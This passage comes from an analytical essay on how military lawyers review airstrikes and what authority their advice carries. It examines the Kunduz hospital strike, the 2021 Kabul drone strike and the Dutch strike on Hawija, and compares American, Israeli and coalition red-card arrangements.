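Even this average is optimistic. It falls to 12 minutes if meals, briefings and planned targets take up four hours of the shift. Requests also tend to arrive together, because a battle produces many at once. If three must be reviewed in the same ten minutes, the lawyer has just over three minutes for each. A second lawyer would double the average time per request over the shift, but those three would still get less than seven minutes each.

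If a careful review takes half an hour, one lawyer can review 24 of the 40 strikes in a 12-hour shift. The other 16 must wait, go ahead without a lawyer, or take time from the other reviews. An armed force that promises legal review of every strike therefore has to say how many lawyers it will provide at its busiest hour. Software that speeds up target selection would make the shortage worse unless the number of lawyers also rose.

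### Civilian deaths in unplanned strikes

The best-known evidence that fast strikes are more dangerous comes from Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* (2008), a study of airstrikes in Afghanistan. "Troops in contact" is the military term for soldiers already fighting the enemy. Researchers built a database of every reported airstrike from November 2005 to July 2008. They took the number of bombs from the US air command's daily summaries, using the lowest figure when the wording was vague. Their data on deaths came from the United Nations mission, the Afghan human rights commission, a security office for aid groups, hospitals and the press. They also did field research and interviewed Afghan, American and NATO officials. The 2008 figures rest mainly on the security office and press reports because the other bodies had not finished their investigations.

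| Period | Civilians killed by airstrikes | Bombings that killed them | Average per bombing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 116 | 13 | 8.9 |
| 2007 | 321 | 22 | 14.6 |
| January to July 2008 | at least 119 | 12 | 9.9 |

Planned strikes on suspected Taliban targets harmed civilians only once in 2006 and once in 2007. Almost all the strikes that killed many civilians were rapid responses. In some, small special forces teams called for bombs when they came under attack, or aircraft pursued insurgents into villages. In others, American forces acted under rules that allowed self-defence before an attack had begun.

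Jones and others cite this finding as a warning about speed, but the totals alone don't prove that unplanned strikes were more likely to kill civilians. If "one case" means one bombing, 33 of the 35 deadly bombings in 2006 and 2007, or 94 per cent, were unplanned. The study does not give the share of all strikes that were unplanned, which is needed for comparison. If that share was 85 per cent, as Jones reports for the later campaign against Islamic State, about 30 of the 35 would have been unplanned even if both kinds were equally dangerous, which is only slightly fewer than 33. Unplanned strikes probably were more dangerous, because they often took place in villages during a fight and relied on poor intelligence.

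The researchers also did not compare strikes a lawyer had reviewed with strikes no lawyer had seen. Planned and emergency strikes differ in intelligence, choice of weapon and distance from friendly troops, as well as in legal review. Any of these could explain the difference in deaths.

In July 2007 the United States and NATO announced that they would use smaller bombs and delay attacks that might harm civilians. American planners said they had orders to withdraw where they could when troops came under fire, rather than immediately call for aircraft. Airstrikes killed 49 civilians in the last five months of the year, far fewer than in the months before, even though the tonnage of bombs rose. The new tactics may have helped, but Human Rights Watch gives more weight to the fact that bombing shifted towards thinly populated mountains. Civilian deaths were rising again by mid-2008.

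On 4 March 2007, insurgents fired a rocket at an American outpost and missed. Pilots saw two men with rifles leave the area and enter a compound in Nijrab district, in Kapisa province. After an hour of mortar fire from the outpost, an aircraft dropped two 2,000-pound bombs on the main house, killing five women, three children and an elderly man. A military spokesman said the Americans had not known civilians were there. A relative of the family said American soldiers had searched the house the day before and seen the women and children inside. If the relative is right, someone in the American force knew civilians had been in the house and had an hour to report it before the bombing.

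Having more time does not guarantee a correct identification either. In 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed two family homes in Mosul that the American military had misidentified as an Islamic State car-bomb compound. Basim Razzo, whom Jones interviewed, was the only survivor.

### How the lawyer drops out

Many fast strikes never reach a lawyer, mainly because they are treated as self-defence. American rules of engagement let forces respond to a hostile act, such as gunfire, or to demonstrated hostile intent (signs that an attack is about to happen). Commanders always keep this right, so the officer on the spot can approve the strike himself. Soldiers under fire cannot wait for a headquarters to answer, and few lawyers would want them to. But the people requesting the strike are also the ones who call it self-defence, and doing so bypasses the legal review that might show they are wrong.

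The officer on the spot often has no lawyer with him. Armies put most of their lawyers at higher headquarters, and companies and patrols in contact with the enemy can reach them only by radio, if at all. At the headquarters, several operations may be under way at once, and the lawyer has to choose between them. Jones adds that the lawyer may be at the gym, in the shower or on the other side of the base when the call comes.

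Commanders also differ in how close they want their lawyers. Some keep one beside them day and night, while others prefer one "on the end of a pager". Lawyers told Jones that they had to earn their place by introducing themselves to the other specialists, asking for more intelligence and inviting themselves to meetings. Having a lawyer in the room may not prevent a bad strike, because the commander can ignore the advice, as one did before an attack on a civilian convoy in Afghanistan.

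The law still applies when no lawyer is involved. Jones points out that armed forces build legal principles into their procedures and training, so a pilot or a patrol leader applies those principles without asking anyone. This works as long as the pilot and the patrol leader understand the rules in the same way, which they did not in Kunduz.

### The hospital at Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship, a large aircraft with side-firing guns, attacked a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz. Doctors Without Borders (MSF, 2016), which ran the hospital, counted 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. The official investigators blamed "human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures", according to the American public broadcaster KPBS (2016). They concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital, but MSF disagreed.

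Cox (2020), in *Answers to MSF's Questions in Response to the U.S. Military Investigation*, reconstructs the decision from the investigators' evidence. Cox is a former Army judge advocate who had designed training on the strike for other military lawyers. American special forces and Afghan troops were holding a compound in the city. An Afghan convoy was preparing to retake an Afghan intelligence service building, and the American ground commander wanted the gunship to protect it. When the crew entered the building's coordinates, their sensors pointed at the middle of a field. They asked for a description, and the commander obtained one through an interpreter, who relied on Afghan soldiers and a telephone. The description was of a long, T-shaped building in a walled compound. About 400 metres from the field, the crew found a T-shaped building, which was the hospital.

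They watched it for 68 minutes and saw no weapons. Cox argues that they fired anyway because of the word "hostile", which has three meanings in American military use:

| Use of "hostile" | What it means | When forces may attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile act or hostile intent | Someone is attacking or is about to | In self-defence, on the local commander's authority |
| Declared hostile force | A senior authority has named a group as the enemy | On identification, whatever its members are doing |
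| Hostile, in ordinary speech | On the enemy's side | The word alone gives no authority |

The ground commander wanted the gunship to destroy heavy weapons and strongpoints that threatened the convoy. His air controller told the crew that the Taliban held the compound, so the nine people visible there were "hostile". He was using the word in its ordinary sense, but crew members later said they had understood him to say the people were "declared hostile", which would have let them fire without seeing any threat. Nobody involved had the power to declare them hostile. But the controller had justified the strike as self-defence, so it needed no approval above the ground commander.

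The self-defence justification also slowed the attempt to stop the attack. MSF phoned the American military at 2:19 a.m., 11 minutes after the firing began. At 2:33 someone came into the special operations headquarters and said that the aircraft was hitting the trauma centre. The officer whom Cox takes to be the chief of operations there later said that his first reaction was to do nothing, because he gave ground commanders the benefit of the doubt in self-defence. The gunship fired its last round at 2:37, and he called for a ceasefire at 2:38. These times come from the official inquiry, but MSF estimates that the attack lasted an hour or more.

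No rule required anyone to put this strike to a lawyer. The crew watched the building for more than an hour, so there was time for a legal review, but none took place because the strike was described as self-defence.

A lawyer would not necessarily have caught the mistake. The ground commander believed that the convoy was under attack, and a lawyer who heard only his account would probably have agreed that he could defend it. The crew could see that the convoy was nowhere near the building, and the aircraft's video places it five kilometres away when the firing began. A lawyer listening to both the commander and the crew could have asked what hostile act the crew had seen, and they had seen none. Cox believes that the crew would not have fired if they had understood what the commander wanted.

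Better information would also have prevented the attack. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list. Cox's explanation is weak here because confusion over "hostile" explains why the crew thought they were allowed to fire, but not why they were aiming at a hospital. If they had been watching the right building, the same confusion might have led to an attack that broke the rules of engagement but killed no patients.

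Cox and the official investigators also disagree about blame. The investigators found that the personnel "did not attempt to distinguish" combatants from non-combatants. Cox calls this plainly wrong, since the crew spent over an hour trying to find the correct target. His argument is stronger on that point, but the crew could have tried to distinguish and still taken too little care. Cox himself concludes that the navigator and the fire control officer failed to take feasible precautions because they did not resolve their doubts about the rules. He still supports the decision not to prosecute anyone and puts most of the blame on the military's training and terminology. He is well informed but not detached, because former colleagues of his had advised the commanders who made that decision.

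### The car in Kabul

The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 was more purely a mistake of fact. During the American evacuation, a drone crew followed a white car for about eight hours, believing that its driver was preparing an Islamic State attack on the airport. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Jones recalls in his Lieber Institute article that the strike was once described as "righteous" and that the Pentagon later called it a "tragic mistake".

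Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, investigated the strike and announced in November 2021 that he found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs). The drone's video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but Said thought a viewer could easily have missed the child in real time.

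Said publicly explained the error in terms of how people had interpreted the evidence, and did not attribute it to legal advice. The legal question was easy given what the crew believed. A car carrying a bomb towards a crowded airport is a lawful target, and stopping it would justify a serious risk to bystanders. A lawyer who accepted that description would have had little to object to, however well he knew the law. He could have helped by asking what an innocent man might be doing on the same journey, and whether anyone had looked for children where the car stopped. An intelligence officer ordered to argue against the prevailing theory could have asked the same questions, perhaps with more authority.

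The staff did not correct the error during eight hours of surveillance because they spent that time collecting more signs of what they already suspected. A longer legal review at the end would have started from the same mistaken account.

### Taking the lawyer out of the link

Some officers now want fewer strikes to pass through a lawyer. Major Matthew Smith, a US Army judge advocate and former tank platoon leader, argues for this in *Empowering Army Leaders*, a 2026 article in the Army's artillery bulletin. He has in mind a large war against an enemy who can find a headquarters by its radio signals and destroy it. At present, he explains, information can travel from the sensor that finds a target to a lawyer at a command post, and then to the weapon. He wants it to go straight from the sensor to the weapon. Each transmission saved makes the command post harder to find, and the weapon fires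 sooner.

Smith also argues that the lawyer is often absent already. During exercises at the Army's National Training Center in California, brigade lawyers are usually at the main command post or in the rear, and rarely in the small forward command posts that control much of the fighting. This is the informed impression of one judge advocate who observes exercises there, whom Smith interviewed by telephone.

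Smith's answer is to teach commanders the legal limits before the war. Lawyers would run practical exercises and simulations for officers at every level, especially company commanders. The Army would set up legal training teams, assign more judge advocates to teaching and rewrite its doctrine, which assumes that lawyers support commanders directly. Smith quotes a brigade commander who told his lawyer that he could not think of a question he would need to ask during the fighting if the lawyer did his job beforehand. Smith would keep the lawyers, and he presents the training as preparation for times when their advice is unavailable.

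He concedes that the plan is in tension with what he describes as a Geneva Conventions requirement for "reasonably accessible" legal advice. The tension is smaller than he suggests, because Article 82 does not specify how many advisers a state needs or where it must place them. A state could comply by having lawyers at division headquarters and well-trained captains at the front. It would find compliance harder if commanders stopped consulting lawyers they could easily reach.

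The practical objection is more serious. Smith assumes the main danger is officers who do not know the law, but Cox found abundant evidence that the people involved at Kunduz had been thoroughly trained in the law and the rules of engagement. They still misunderstood one another. More classes might have cleared up the confusion over "hostile" if the instructors had noticed it, but by Cox's account the Army still had not identified the problem five years later. An officer also cannot learn from training that the building on his screen is a hospital.

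A lawyer gives the commander a second person's view of the strike as well as legal knowledge. Liddick worked among colleagues who had just lost a friend, and he saw it as his duty to remain unemotional. A commander who does the legal analysis himself has to stay detached while he is also responsible for winning the fight and for his soldiers' lives. Smith recommends this change together with more permissive rules of engagement, so the commander would lose his adviser at the same time as he gained wider discretion.

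Smith is right about cases where calling the lawyer would get people killed or the advice would arrive too late. A battery commander under fire from enemy guns needs to know the law already. His argument is much weaker for strikes like the one at Kunduz, where the crew had 68 minutes, or for a drone that circles for hours over a city with no enemy air defences. An army could train its captains as he proposes and still require them to call a lawyer whenever they have a working radio and the target can wait.

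## What force the lawyer's opinion has

When a legal adviser says a strike is unlawful, an American commander can overrule the lawyer and attack at his own risk. An Israeli commander is required to obey the lawyer, at least formally. In a coalition, a national officer can refuse his own country's part in the strike, but another country's aircraft may then carry it out.

### Advice in the American system

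Baker and colleagues describe the American rule as "JAGs advise; commanders decide", and add that commanders decide "as between lawfully available options". A commander may therefore choose the riskier of two lawful strikes, or call off a lawful one, whatever his lawyer thinks, but the rule gives him no right to choose an unlawful strike.

Schmitt and Merriam (2015) point out in *The tyranny of context* that a judge advocate's opinion binds nobody involved in targeting, although a commander who disregards it does so at his own risk. Suppose the lawyer in the roadside case says that nothing in the pictures suggests the diggers are hostile, so firing would be unlawful. The battalion commander can still give the order, and the lawyer has no power to stop it. A superior could countermand it, and the artillery crew would have to refuse an order they knew to be clearly unlawful, but the crew cannot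 see the drone's pictures.

According to Baker and colleagues, a commander is accountable for everything his unit does or fails to do, regardless of legal advice. Under this broad military principle, he can lose his post over mistakes he knew nothing about. Command responsibility in international criminal law is narrower. A superior is guilty of his subordinates' war crimes if he knew about them, or had information from which he should have known, and did not take the feasible steps to prevent or punish them. A commander who orders an unlawful attack is directly liable for the order.

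Legal advice does not excuse an unlawful attack, because the people who plan and decide on the attack must themselves check the target, take precautions and weigh civilian harm. A lawyer cannot release them from those duties. Otherwise a commander could make any strike lawful by finding a lawyer willing to approve it.

The advice can still matter as evidence. A commander who gave his lawyer all the facts and followed an honest opinion can more easily show that he acted in good faith. If he kept doubtful intelligence from the lawyer, the opinion does little to help him. If he overrode a clear warning, prosecutors can use it to show what he knew.

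Under the Rendulic rule, courts judge a commander on what he knew at the time. In *Inside the Kill Chain* (Levin and Jones, 2024), an interview about his research, Craig Jones points out that a cynical commander could benefit from not knowing. Jones would prefer to ask what the commander should have known. The law already does this in part, since an attacker must do everything feasible to check the target, and a commander who avoids asking obvious questions has not done that.

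### What an overruled lawyer can do

The lawyer's client is the armed service rather than the commander. Under the Army's rules, an Army lawyer's client is the Army, and the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Legal Support* (2025) describes a staff judge advocate's client as the Department of the Navy. This usually makes no practical difference, because the service wants the commander to succeed, but it matters when he intends to break the law. The lawyer then owes loyalty to the service and cannot keep the plan secret to protect the commander. For the same reason, a commander who faces charges over a strike needs a different lawyer.

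An overruled lawyer can first go up the technical chain, which runs from military lawyers to more senior military lawyers and is separate from the line of command. In practice, this means calling the lawyer at the next headquarters. That lawyer cannot cancel the strike either, and can stop it only by taking the objection to his own commander, who has the authority to cancel it.

Sometimes the objection starts at a higher level of command, because Marine commanders too junior to have their own lawyer generally use the one on a superior's staff. The battalion commander in the roadside case does this when he phones the brigade. If he overrules that lawyer, the lawyer can go directly to the brigade commander.

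The lawyer can also report a suspected violation, as all American service members must. A report may lead to an investigation, but usually too late to save anyone. The lawyer can also refuse to take part, for instance by declining to sign a legal review. Lacking a lawyer's backing may make the commander reconsider, but he can still go ahead with the strike unless his orders require a lawyer's approval.

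These remedies depend heavily on time. For a strike planned over weeks, a senior lawyer can read the whole file and talk to the general. In the roadside case, a lawyer who phones a higher headquarters may find that the guns have already fired. Laws protect the independence of the lawyer's advice, but they do not require the commander to follow it.

### Binding opinions in Israel

Israel gives its military lawyers more power. Their head, the Military Advocate General, is a general whom the defence minister appoints on the recommendation of the military's chief of staff. Schmitt and Merriam write that the Military Advocate General's decisions on operational law, including targeting, bind the military. The Military Advocate General ranks below the chief of staff but answers only to the attorney general, a civilian, on questions of law.

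The lawyers who work on targets report to Israel's Military Advocate General through their own department, rather than to the commanders they advise. When Schmitt and Merriam wrote, the corps had about 1,000 lawyers, roughly 300 of them on active duty. In wartime, several dozen specialists formed an Operational Law Apparatus, which Israel created in 2007 after the 2006 Lebanon war. Every division in combat had at least three legal advisers.

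The lawyers use a checklist to review each planned target and give it one of three labels:

| Label | What the lawyers have decided | What the commander may do |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | The target is a military objective | Attack it, subject to proportionality and precautions |
| Conditional | The target is a military objective, but an attack is lawful only in certain circumstances | Attack it if the conditions hold, such as striking a bridge only at night, when no civilians are crossing |
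| Not Approved | The evidence does not show a military objective, or any attack would cause excessive civilian harm | Nothing, unless more senior lawyers change the decision |

A commander who disagrees can take the dispute up the chain of command, but the Military Advocate General settles it, subject to the attorney general. Before the attack, the staff must verify an approved target again and reconsider proportionality. If significant new intelligence appears, they must consult everyone involved again, including the legal adviser. Senior officers in the air force's operations centre usually make the final decision, and they can refuse a lawful strike for reasons of policy or publicity.

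Schmitt and Merriam know targeting well, one as a retired US Air Force targeting officer and judge advocate and the other as a serving Army judge advocate. But their account rests largely on access the Israeli military gave them in December 2014 and February 2015 and on interviews with unnamed officers. They acknowledge that readers might suspect a pro-Israeli bias. They examined the system rather than any particular attack, so their account is good evidence of what the rules were but weaker evidence of how often lawyers used their power to refuse.

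An earlier episode suggests practice could differ from the rules. Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, told Jones about a meeting in the early 2000s. Officers wanted to attack a building where they believed Hamas, the Palestinian armed group, was interrogating an Israeli informant, but did not know who was in the buildings next door. They asked Reisner for a yes or no. As Jones retells it in Levin and Jones, Reisner replied that he was only an adviser and the decision was theirs. He then observed that no washing was hanging outside, inferred that nobody was home, and in effect cleared the strike.

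Schmitt and Merriam cite a 1976 military order on the corps, issued long before this meeting. Yet one of the corps's most senior lawyers described himself as an adviser while the officers treated him as the decision-maker. His inference was also poor, because an empty washing line may just mean that nobody had done any washing. If officers will treat the lawyer's opinion as a ruling, the quality of his reasoning matters more than his title.

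A binding opinion can clear a strike as well as stop one. On 15 May 2021 Israel destroyed the Jalaa Tower in Gaza, which contained about sixty flats and the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz, quoted in Levin and Jones, reported that the Military Advocate General had "ruled" that the attack would not break international law. Jones argues that such rulings help armed forces to justify violence. He cites Tzipi Livni, a former Israeli foreign minister, who spoke of a "legal iron dome" over the military, a reference to the country's missile defence system.

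The commander who orders a strike remains responsible for it under international law, but an officer who obeyed a binding ruling has an obvious defence to offer. The Military Advocate General also decides whether to open a criminal investigation into a suspected violation. Schmitt and Merriam emphasise that the lawyers who advise on strikes and those who handle investigations work separately and share only one superior, the Military Advocate General. This separation protects the junior lawyers from pressure, but one officer is still in charge of both the department that cleared a target and the decision on whether anyone committed a crime by attacking it.

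By March 2015 the Military Advocate General had ordered 126 preliminary inquiries into incidents in the previous summer's Gaza war, and six had led to criminal investigations. Dozens of the inquiries were still open, so these figures are weak evidence of how strict the system was. Israel's Supreme Court provides some outside control. It has heard petitions about military tactics while fighting was under way, and it outlawed the practice of sending neighbours to warn people whom soldiers were about to arrest.

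Schmitt and Merriam finished their research more than eight years before the Gaza war that began in October 2023, so their findings cannot show whether lawyers reviewed targets in the same way during that war, or what standing the corps had in 2025 and 2026. A commander's formal duty to obey a "Not Approved" label would have limited civilian harm only if the lawyers saw the target, had time to study it and were willing to refuse.

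### The red card

Countries in a coalition usually keep the right to stay out of particular strikes. A national officer called a red card holder can refuse to let their country take part in a strike. The name comes from the card a football referee uses to send off a player.

The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), a Dutch commission of inquiry, describes how the Netherlands used its "red card", the power to refuse a strike, in the American-led campaign against Islamic State. The commander of the Dutch F-16 detachment in Jordan formally held the card but delegated its use to officers at the air operations centre in Qatar, all of them pilots. They checked whether each proposed strike met the law of armed conflict and the stricter Dutch rules of engagement. They could refuse a strike or ask for a change, such as a different hour, and had to consult their superiors if in doubt.

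The delegated officers could accept a strike on their own only if the collateral damage estimate predicted no civilian casualties, though damage to buildings was acceptable. If it predicted any civilian casualties, they had to refuse or consult the commander in Jordan, who could ask The Hague. This limit was an order and was stricter than the law required.

A red card is a true veto over the use of a country's own aircraft and bombs, but it cannot protect the people at the target if another coalition member is willing to attack them. For planned strikes, its holder has to use it in advance. The Dutch officer in Qatar could only watch during a planned strike because he had already given his answer. When aircraft were supporting troops on the ground, he judged requests as they came in.

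The commission found no sign that a Dutch officer had ever used the card during a strike. The Netherlands released weapons more than 2,100 times over its two periods in the campaign, according to a government letter to parliament. Officers did, however, sometimes decline proposals at an early stage. One remembered consulting The Hague about a proposed attack on a chlorine gas plant that risked civilian casualties, which the Netherlands then turned down. In May 2015 the Dutch rejected another mission because video showed civilians near the target.

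### The strike on Hawija

In the spring of 2015 Islamic State was increasingly using car bombs against Iraqi towns and checkpoints. It prepared some of them in two sheds in an industrial zone in Hawija, a northern town it controlled. The coalition had been working on this target since December 2014. The two Dutch officers with the red card reached Qatar on 11 and 18 May, about two to three weeks before the attack.

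Analysts predicted that the strike would kill no civilians and listed a shed as the only other structure at risk, according to American documents that The Intercept (2022) obtained. Their method ignores secondary explosions, so the estimate did not account for any explosives in the building. Under doctrine, the commander was supposed to allow for those using his own knowledge and experience.

An inquiry that the Dutch defence ministry completed in June 2016 and later published found that the Dutch red card holder knew the damage could exceed the estimate, according to the monitoring group Airwars. According to other ministry papers reported by DutchNews.nl (2020), the reason for going ahead was that the expected knock-on effect was "not excessive given the expected military advantage".

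That is the test for proportionality, but the Dutch order was stricter. If officers thought a secondary explosion might kill even one civilian, the strike might have been lawful but beyond what the red card holder could accept alone. If they expected the explosion to damage only property, they needed a reason to expect that, and the estimate could not provide one.

The Dutch officers took one precaution, moving the attack from nine in the evening to midnight. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026), in an addendum to its report, repeats its finding that this was careful. But people lived in the zone as well as working there, and families displaced by the war had moved in, so the change helped less than it would have if people had only worked there. The commission concluded that both the Dutch and the American military should have known that the area was inhabited.

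Two Dutch F-16s bombed the sheds on the night of 2 June 2015. The explosives inside blew up and destroyed much of the industrial zone and parts of the neighbouring residential districts. The commission puts the civilian death toll at 70 or more. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that interviewed 119 victims and visited Hawija several times, counts at least 85.

The American chief of targets later wrote, in documents that The Intercept published, that nobody could have predicted the size of the explosion and that "secondary effects are impossible to estimate with any level of accuracy". That may be right, but it does not justify predicting zero deaths. A bomb factory was likely to contain explosives, and if nobody could calculate their effect, the number of expected deaths was unknown. A red card holder whose authority covered only strikes with no expected deaths therefore had good reason to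 refer the decision to his superiors.

The commission mainly concluded that the intelligence services failed to notice how much explosive the sheds held. It also found that the American commander knowingly took a risk by going ahead with limited intelligence and a residential district nearby. He gave great weight to the deaths that the car bombs would otherwise cause.

The Dutch could do little to check the American information. Much of it came from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The red card holders saw only part of it and had no intelligence specialist with them. Their legal adviser was in Jordan, because the Five Eyes restrictions had originally kept him out of the process in Qatar. The allies partly lifted those restrictions in February 2015, and in May the defence ministry decided to move the lawyer. He started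 work in Qatar at the end of June, after the strike. The commission calls staffing the centre this way a conscious risk.

Denmark had sent a red card holder, a lawyer and an intelligence officer to Qatar from the start. A Danish air warfare specialist told the commission that when the Danes refused missions, it was usually because their intelligence officer found the evidence too weak. This is one official's recollection, but it fits what went wrong at Hawija. A lawyer in Qatar could have asked what a prediction of zero meant for a building full of explosives, and an intelligence officer could have asked how much explosive was there. The answer to the second question might have stopped the strike.

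Nobody was quick to take responsibility for the Hawija airstrike. The Dutch detachment commander thought civilian deaths were possible as soon as he saw the video of the explosion, and he told his contacts in The Hague. But on the official form, which Dutch prosecutors use to decide whether to investigate, he ticked "no" for suspected civilian harm because he had seen no "hard evidence", according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025). Three weeks after the attack, ministers told parliament that they knew of no civilian casualties from Dutch airstrikes in Iraq.

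The public learned of the Dutch role only in 2019, through journalists. DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports that the commission criticised Jeanine Hennis, the minister at the time, for repeatedly giving parliament wrong information. The ministry told the commission that it had overwritten video from the morning after the strike, but the recording was found at an air base in Leeuwarden in March 2025. The government apologised that month. In June 2026 parliament asked the government to examine limited payments to individual victims with well-documented cases, according to a Dutch government briefing note.

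### Advice or a veto

| Arrangement | Who can stop a strike on legal grounds | If that person objects | Who answers for the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| American advice | The commander or a superior | The strike does not go ahead | The commander |
| Israeli binding opinion | The reviewing lawyers, with disputes going to the Military Advocate General | The commander may not attack | The commander, though he can point to the lawyers' ruling |
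| Coalition red card | A national officer, who may not be a lawyer | That country drops out, but another may attack | The commander who approved the strike and the country that carried it out |

The main argument for the American arrangement is that it leaves one person in charge. If a lawyer could block strikes, a commander might treat the lack of a veto as proof that a strike was lawful and stop considering its lawfulness himself. Baker and colleagues call the commander's accountability foundational to American military doctrine.

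In practice, the advisory rule does not guarantee that commanders feel this responsibility. In Levin and Jones, Jones says that eight of the ten American commanders he asked held the lawyer responsible for a targeting operation, and the other two called the responsibility joint. The sample is small, but these officers had misunderstood, or did not believe, the most basic rule about their own lawyers. Giving lawyers a veto would probably make this worse. At Hawija, American intelligence services, an American commander, and the Dutch officers who accepted the mission shared responsibility, and the Netherlands did not publicly admit its part for four years.

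Another reason to prefer advice to a veto is that commanders may be more candid with an adviser. American lawyers usually belong to the unit they advise, and Schmitt and Merriam believe that commanders are therefore as open with them as with any other staff officer. The two saw less of this trust in Israel, where some commanders were surprisingly confident that they could apply the law themselves. If a lawyer can forbid a strike, commanders may mention it later and disclose fewer of its weaknesses, and a ruling based on incomplete facts gives little protection.

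But belonging to the unit can also make a lawyer less willing to object. Schmitt and Merriam accept that advisers are sometimes inclined to tell the commander what he wants to hear, and that Israeli lawyers are better protected from this pressure because other lawyers assess their work. They also think the Israeli structure makes lawyers more likely to report possible violations. Their evidence for both effects comes from interviews and professional experience, so it cannot show which is larger.

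Speed is a weaker reason to deny lawyers a veto than it seems. The lawyer who held a table tennis paddle in Baghdad had something close to a veto, and a review there sometimes took seconds. A veto causes serious delay when the lawyer is absent or has too many strikes to review, but requiring commanders to ask for advice would cause the same delay. Either rule needs an exception for troops under fire.

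The best argument for giving lawyers a veto is that a commander can ignore advice. One did so before the attack on a civilian convoy in Afghanistan that Jones describes, and a binding objection could have prevented it. But advice alone can stop an attack, as it did when a general followed his lawyer's advice and let Mullah Omar drive away. If the men with Omar were bodyguards, the advice was mistaken and the Americans lost a lawful target. Under a veto, the general could not have corrected that mistake.

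In several of the worst cases, nobody overruled a lawyer. No lawyer reviewed the Kunduz strike. In Kabul, a lawyer who accepted the staff's account of the car would have had no reason to veto the strike. At Hawija, a Dutch officer had a veto and did not use it. Giving lawyers more power would not have changed any of these strikes unless they had also received better information or been consulted earlier.

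A full veto would also give lawyers decisions they are poorly placed to make. Whether the expected deaths are excessive depends partly on the operations staff's view of the target's value, while whether a house is a military objective is largely a legal question once the facts are clear. The case for a veto is therefore stronger when the target is plainly civilian than when the dispute is about proportionality.

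An armed force could instead let the lawyer's objection delay a strike until a superior commander, advised by his own lawyer, had decided, unless troops needed immediate defence. American forces already used a similar procedure for strikes above the casualty threshold. One commander would still make the decision and answer for it, but the commander who received the legal warning could no longer dismiss it alone. This rule might have stopped the attack on the convoy, but it would not have helped at Hawija unless someone had known enough about the sheds to object.

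## How commanders seek, weigh and disregard legal advice

The formal rules set out what a commander may do once his lawyer has given an opinion, but they have less influence on whether he asks for one, how he puts the question and how seriously he takes the answer. Those depend largely on how the commander and lawyer work together. Much of the public evidence about that working relationship comes from two sets of interviews.

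In *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield*, Dickinson (2009), a law professor, examined how lawyers who work alongside troops can help bring battlefield decisions into line with international law. She drew on interviews with about twenty US judge advocates, most of whom had served in Iraq or Afghanistan. She took her framework from organisational theory, the study of how an institution's structure and culture affect what its members do.

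Jones's research involved more people and the forces of two countries. His dissertation, *The war lawyers*, draws on more than 50 interviews with lawyers and military operators, most of them American or Israeli, and the total later passed 60. He met them on bases, in cafes and in their homes, and also spoke to some commanders.

Both studies are better evidence of how advice works than of how often it fails. The interviewees were people willing to talk about their jobs, and Dickinson interviewed only lawyers. A lawyer who remembers changing a commander's mind may not know that the commander had already decided to wait. Dickinson is suitably cautious in concluding that lawyers "appear" to work best when their organisation has certain features.

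### What makes an adviser effective

Dickinson treats the judge advocate as a kind of compliance officer, like those at banks and chemical companies whose job is to see that colleagues follow the rules. She identifies four conditions that help such a person succeed: working alongside the operational staff, being committed to the rules, belonging to an independent hierarchy, and having a link to penalties for breaking them.

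Working beside the planners matters because a lawyer then hears about a strike while they can still change it easily. James Baker saw what happens when lawyers are absent while he was legal adviser to the National Security Council, which advises the president. In *Judge Advocates General* (2025), the transcript of a discussion at CNAS, an American think tank, he says that officials do not wait for the lawyer but "move on without you".

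Commitment to the rules is a separate condition because a lawyer who fits in well but cares only about the mission is little use as a check. Baker admired his judge advocates' determination to get things done, but found that it led them to look for ways to say yes. He told them the mission was to get to yes "with honor" and with the Constitution intact. He also advises lawyers to explain why a rule exists, because officials under stress did not always begin by asking what the law was.

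The technical chain is an independent hierarchy through which junior lawyers get support from senior ones, which judge advocates call "top cover". A captain who tells a colonel that the colonel's plan is illegal is contradicting a much more senior officer. If the captain can add that the general's lawyer agrees, the colonel has to consider what the general will think. This support can work without a formal appeal, because a commander who knows that his lawyer could call headquarters has a reason to settle the matter first.

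The possibility of punishment gives legal advice weight both before and after a strike. Judge advocates prosecute soldiers and advise on discipline, so a commander who ignores one knows that others may later examine what he did. But the lawyer who gave the advice cannot punish him, and an investigation may take months. The possibility of punishment is also most likely to deter officers who expect the strike to go wrong, and commanders who overrule their lawyers usually expect it to go well.

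### How lawyers get a hearing

Much of the skill that judge advocates describe is timing and tact. They try to raise objections before the meeting where the commander will decide. If a lawyer calls a target illegal in front of twenty officers, the planner who chose it will defend it, and the commander has to take sides. The same planner, told an hour earlier, may just move the aim point, and the commander never sees the original plan.

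They also try to offer a lawful alternative when they object. A lawyer who only refuses soon becomes known as "Dr. No", and staff stop consulting him. In the roadside case, he could tell the battalion commander to keep the drone on the diggers and fire only if they put something in the hole that looks like a bomb. This gives the commander something to do and produces the evidence he lacks. The advice is still a refusal for now, and the lawyer has to make that clear.

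Judge advocates add that they have to earn trust as soldiers. Commanders are more inclined to believe a lawyer who says a plan is unlawful if he understands the weapons and shares the unit's discomforts. Rear Admiral James McPherson, a former Judge Advocate General of the Navy, told the CNAS audience that the admirals he worked for always included him in their inner circle. He attributed this to their experience and wisdom and called himself very fortunate, which suggests he did not think every lawyer could count on it.

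Advice of this kind leaves few traces. David Deptula, the retired Air Force general who criticised the zero casualty threshold, was the principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. In *Airpower, Law and the Warfighter's Perspective* (2023), he remembers only one legal "no" in the campaign. Planners wanted to destroy a statue of Saddam Hussein and the monument of crossed swords in central Baghdad, but a lawyer objected that they were historical monuments.

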